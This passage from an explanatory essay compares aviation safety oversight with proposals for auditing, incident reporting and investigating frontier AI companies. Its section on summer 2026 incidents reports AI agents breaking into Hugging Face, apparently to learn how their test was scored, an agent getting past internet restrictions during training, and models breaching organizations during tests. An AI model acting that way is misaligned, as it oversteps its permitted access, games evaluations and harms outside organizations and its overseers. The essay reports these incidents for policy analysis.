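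n = ln(100) / (2 × (10⁻⁹)²) ≈ 2.3 × 10¹⁸

images. At a million images a second, the test would take about 73,000 years. A formula better suited to rare failures would cut this to about 4.6 billion images if the system never failed, but those images would still have to represent real roads fairly.

The assumption of a bell curve is a bigger problem. A one-in-a-billion result is about six standard deviations from the average, but a modest sample can confirm the curve's shape only near the middle. In one check on a language model, the method's estimates were wrong by up to 0.17 percentage points. That error is small for most purposes, but it is 1.7 million times the one-in-a-billion limit the method is meant to certify.

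Levy and Perl acknowledge that the certificate wouldn't cover deliberate attacks or unfamiliar conditions, and that language models often fail the bell-curve test. So the method might eventually work for a car's camera, but it can't measure the risk of a catastrophe from frontier AI. The first stage is more useful because it requires the regulator to publish a number, which people can then dispute.

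*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a federal body could certify AI companies' safety practices. Its model is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which caps what the nuclear industry must pay after an accident. The paper argues that even voluntary standards can have legal force. In 1932, for example, a court found a tugboat's owner negligent for not having a working radio, although most tugs didn't have one. A cap on liability might persuade companies to seek certification, but it would also weaken their motive to prevent the largest disasters.

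### The DO-178 record

Levy and Perl base some of their confidence on DO-178, the standard for airliner software. They write that nobody has attributed a commercial crash to a failure in software certified under it.

As *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* explains, the strictest version of the standard requires a company to trace every requirement forward to code and tests, and every piece of code back to a requirement. Code that has no requirement counts as a fault even if it works. The standard has five levels of rigor, depending on how much harm a failure could do.

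The source that Levy and Perl cite dates from 2011, seven years before the first 737 MAX crash. Their claim may still be literally true if only coding errors count, because the MAX's software did what Boeing's requirements specified. The fault was in the requirements, which let the software act on a single sensor, and 346 people died because of what it did. Even a perfect check of the code against those requirements would have found nothing wrong.

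The claim also leaves out near misses. In October 2008 a Qantas Airbus A330 suddenly pitched down twice off Western Australia, injuring more than 100 people. One of its data units had sent false readings, and the flight control software had a rare weakness in how it filtered them. The crew landed safely, so the accident doesn't count as a crash.

If coding errors have never brought down an airliner, DO-178 still deserves credit, because software faults can be catastrophic: one destroyed the first Ariane 5 rocket. But DO-178 covers only the step from requirements to code, and engineers need other methods to find bad requirements. AI makes both tasks harder. Nobody can write down everything a general-purpose model should and shouldn't do, and developers train the model instead of writing its behavior line by line. A study for Europe's aviation regulator called the link between requirements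 and the finished system "statistical rather than deterministic".

Christo Zietsman's *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* reviewed published rules in nine regulated sectors and found none that required the documents governing an AI system, such as its standing instructions, to be complete. In a companion study, 37% of AI governance documents fell below his quality threshold. He designed the scoring scheme, so the 37% partly reflects his own idea of a good document.

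His best idea comes from DO-330, the aviation standard for software tools. A company that wants to use an approved tool in new conditions must prove that the old approval still applies. Under the same rule, an AI company that gave its model internet access would have to show that its earlier tests were still valid. This would be an improvement, although even a complete and current document can contain a bad requirement.

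### Reporting without blame

The 1974 TWA crash that led the FAA to require ground-proximity warnings also changed how pilots report mistakes. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had nearly flown into the ground on the same approach. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's. After the crash, the FAA set up a national reporting program, but pilots didn't trust an agency that could take away their licenses, so NASA has run the program since 1976. NASA removes names from the reports, and the FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. Pilots get no such protection for crimes or accidents.

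Higgins suggests adding a button to every AI product so users could report an unsafe answer to both the company and a shared safety organization. This would help with common errors, but less with the most serious near misses, which may happen inside a company before it releases a model.

On August 4, 2026, members of an industry alliance of more than 120 organizations proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) for confidentially reporting AI security incidents and near misses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*. Jacob Krell, a security specialist, told the magazine that near misses would be the most valuable reports because nobody publishes cases where an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) tests a boundary and fails to get through.

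SAFE puts learning ahead of blame, as aviation does, but it would mainly collect reports from organizations, while NASA's program protects individuals who report. The FAA does waive some penalties for airlines that report their own violations, but only if they fix the problem to the agency's satisfaction. SAFE has no regulator to require fixes, so companies could report problems without correcting them.

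Public records are no substitute. The AI Incident Database had reached entry 1,697 by September 2026 (*Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*). That entry is about a police officer who misused a license-plate reader to track a woman. This is a serious abuse, but we learn little from it about how AI systems fail.

Since January 2026, California has required large AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, gives companies 72 hours. California's definition mostly covers incidents in which somebody has been hurt, and the only category that doesn't require harm is a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Both laws create a legal duty to report, which SAFE would not, but California's would leave out many of the near misses that aviation's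 program exists to collect.

### The incidents of summer 2026

Between July 11 and 13, 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on July 16. OpenAI found on July 20 that its agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

Two nonprofit AI safety groups, METR and Redwood Research, also investigated and published their findings on August 26, the same day as OpenAI. METR (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, concluded that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part in the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored.

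The collision near Washington in January 2025 makes a useful comparison:

| | Hugging Face breach | Washington collision |
|---|---|---|
| When did the operators know? | OpenAI linked its agents to the breach a week after it ended | At once |
| Who investigated? | OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research | The NTSB, with technical help from the organizations involved |
| Could outside investigators demand evidence? | No | Yes |
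| When did they first publish findings? | After about six weeks | After about six weeks |
| Who could order a halt? | OpenAI | The FAA |
| Did anyone have to answer their recommendations? | No | Yes, although the FAA could refuse |

METR and Redwood worked quickly, and METR's finding about the motive shows how much investigators can learn from an AI system's records. But as private organizations they depended on what the companies agreed to show them. The NTSB can subpoena documents and witnesses. It lets the manufacturer, the airline and the FAA help establish the facts, but it writes the analysis itself.

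Aviation is also better than AI at applying the lessons of one failure elsewhere. AVweb reports that since the Washington collision, the FAA has reviewed helicopter routes in four other cities and is reviewing them in six more. Nobody had the job of checking whether the failure at one AI company could also happen at others.

No federal agency could halt AI systems the way the FAA can ground aircraft, so OpenAI decided for itself when to stop and resume training. It paused some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until August 28, according to *Path to Astra* (2026). On September 20, another of its agents got past its restrictions during training. OpenAI stopped that run and within days announced a much wider pause covering its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*.

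So the first set of changes failed to prevent another incident within a month of the restart. But OpenAI stopped valuable work even though no one had died, whereas the FAA did not ground the 737 MAX after its first crash. A company under more commercial pressure, or with less public attention, might not stop work in the same situation.

Anthropic was slower to disclose. On July 30 it announced that its models had broken into three organizations during faulty tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). It disclosed a fourth incident in September. An airline, by contrast, has to notify the NTSB of an accident immediately. Anthropic halted its outside cybersecurity tests and paused some training for several weeks.

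### An NTSB for AI

Senator Ed Markey has proposed a Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations that closely copies the NTSB. Its five members would need Senate approval. According to ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe*, they could subpoena evidence and would have to publish their findings, but they couldn't regulate anyone. The bill would also create an anonymous, voluntary system for reporting near misses.

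SC Media's *New bill proposes federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks* reports that AI companies now largely investigate their own breaches, which critics see as a conflict of interest. The proposed board would remove that conflict for major cyber incidents, but it might not have the authority to investigate an AI that deceived its testers without breaking into anything.

It matters that Congress, rather than an administration, would create this board. The Biden administration set up an earlier one, the Cyber Safety Review Board, in 2022 on the model of the NTSB, but it had no subpoena power. In January 2025 the Trump administration dismissed its members while they were investigating Chinese hacking of American telephone companies.

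The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is already investigating several AI companies over possible unfair or deceptive practices. It is expected to compel executives to testify, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). Unlike the NTSB, the FTC is looking for violations it can punish, so an AI company under investigation has good reason to say no more than it must. Companies have less reason to hold back from the NTSB because the law keeps its conclusions out of lawsuits for damages.

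### Outside audit

FAA inspectors check airlines directly, and airlines that want to belong to IATA must also pass its safety audit, usually every two years. IATA's auditors work from a common published standard, so a pass means roughly the same thing for every airline.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest proposal for auditing AI companies. It reviews how outsiders currently assess AI and how audits work in other industries. It recommends that auditors see confidential records, interview staff and examine the whole company, because an AI system can do harm before its developer releases it.

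The proposed audits have four levels of assurance. At the first, which is the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them about a particular system. At the second, they get more access and also judge the company's security and decision-making. Only at the fourth could they rule out serious deception by the company. The third and fourth levels aren't feasible yet, so even a careful auditor might miss something that a company had decided to hide.

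Brundage and colleagues also recommend limits on staff moving between auditors and AI companies, and new ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they judge. An "auditor of auditors" could withdraw accreditation for poor work. Congress created such a body for accounting in 2002, after Enron's auditor approved misleading accounts. Some of the paper's writers work for organizations that already test AI models and might benefit from more auditing, but these rules would also constrain those organizations.

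On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed a one-page White House accord. They promised internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor, and a board committee to review the audits and enforce fixes. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Baker Botts points out that it has no formal enforcement mechanism.

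On December 3 the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month and to set minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. So they may have auditors a month before they have standards to audit against, and each company seems free to write its own standards. The White House said only that the companies "will aim" to have the board committees meet by the end of January.

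The signatories have still promised more than American law requires. California requires large developers to describe how they use outside assessors, but not to hire any. A common standard could make the accord much stronger. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reports that the government may let the industry create its own organization to set one. IATA is an encouraging precedent, but its members also answer to government regulators who can stop them flying.

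Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads Trump's Super Intelligence Force, which has 120 days to recommend what role the government should play. The task force has asked the President's science advisers to study the risks and how to keep control of AI models, according to RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026). It may also consider making companies report security breaches and attempts to get around safeguards, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Such a requirement would be closer to aviation's rules than anything in the accord, but some Democrats in Congress doubt that a task force can replace enforceable law.

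### If the government ran the project

If the government built frontier AI itself, it would be both operator and regulator, as NASA was with the Shuttle. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* draws on interviews with AI safety and governance specialists to describe what such a project would need.

Even a junior engineer could order a training run stopped. One designated official would carry out the order, and a longer pause would need approval from more senior people. Toyota similarly lets any production worker stop the line, and airlines train junior crew members to challenge a captain.

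Before steps such as starting training or letting staff use a new model, the engineers would have to present a safety case, which is a documented argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The project could continue only if a supermajority of a board of technical experts voted to allow it, and Congress would make the board's decisions binding. A separate team would estimate the chance of a catastrophe, so that the people managing the risk didn't also measure it. Staff who thought their warnings had been ignored could take the dispute to an expert panel, as staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can.

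These measures address much of what went wrong before the Challenger launch, because engineers could call a halt themselves and the board would have to demand proof of safety. A single project would also remove the pressure on American companies to race each other.

The pressure to beat another country, which weakened the Apollo quarantine, would remain. According to the proposal, long pauses will probably be necessary because nobody may be able to write a convincing safety case for a very advanced system before training it. The board would have to refuse officials even when they believed that China was close behind, which is when refusing would be hardest. Its members might also fear for their jobs. In May 2025 Trump removed the NTSB's vice chairman, Alvin Brown, before his term ended.

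Most of the proposed safeguards would also be inside the project, where secrecy could hide their failure. The nearest precedent for an outside check is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which Congress created in 1988 to oversee the plants and laboratories that make nuclear weapons. It can examine secret work, and the Energy Secretary must respond to its recommendations, but like the NTSB, it can't order anyone to stop.
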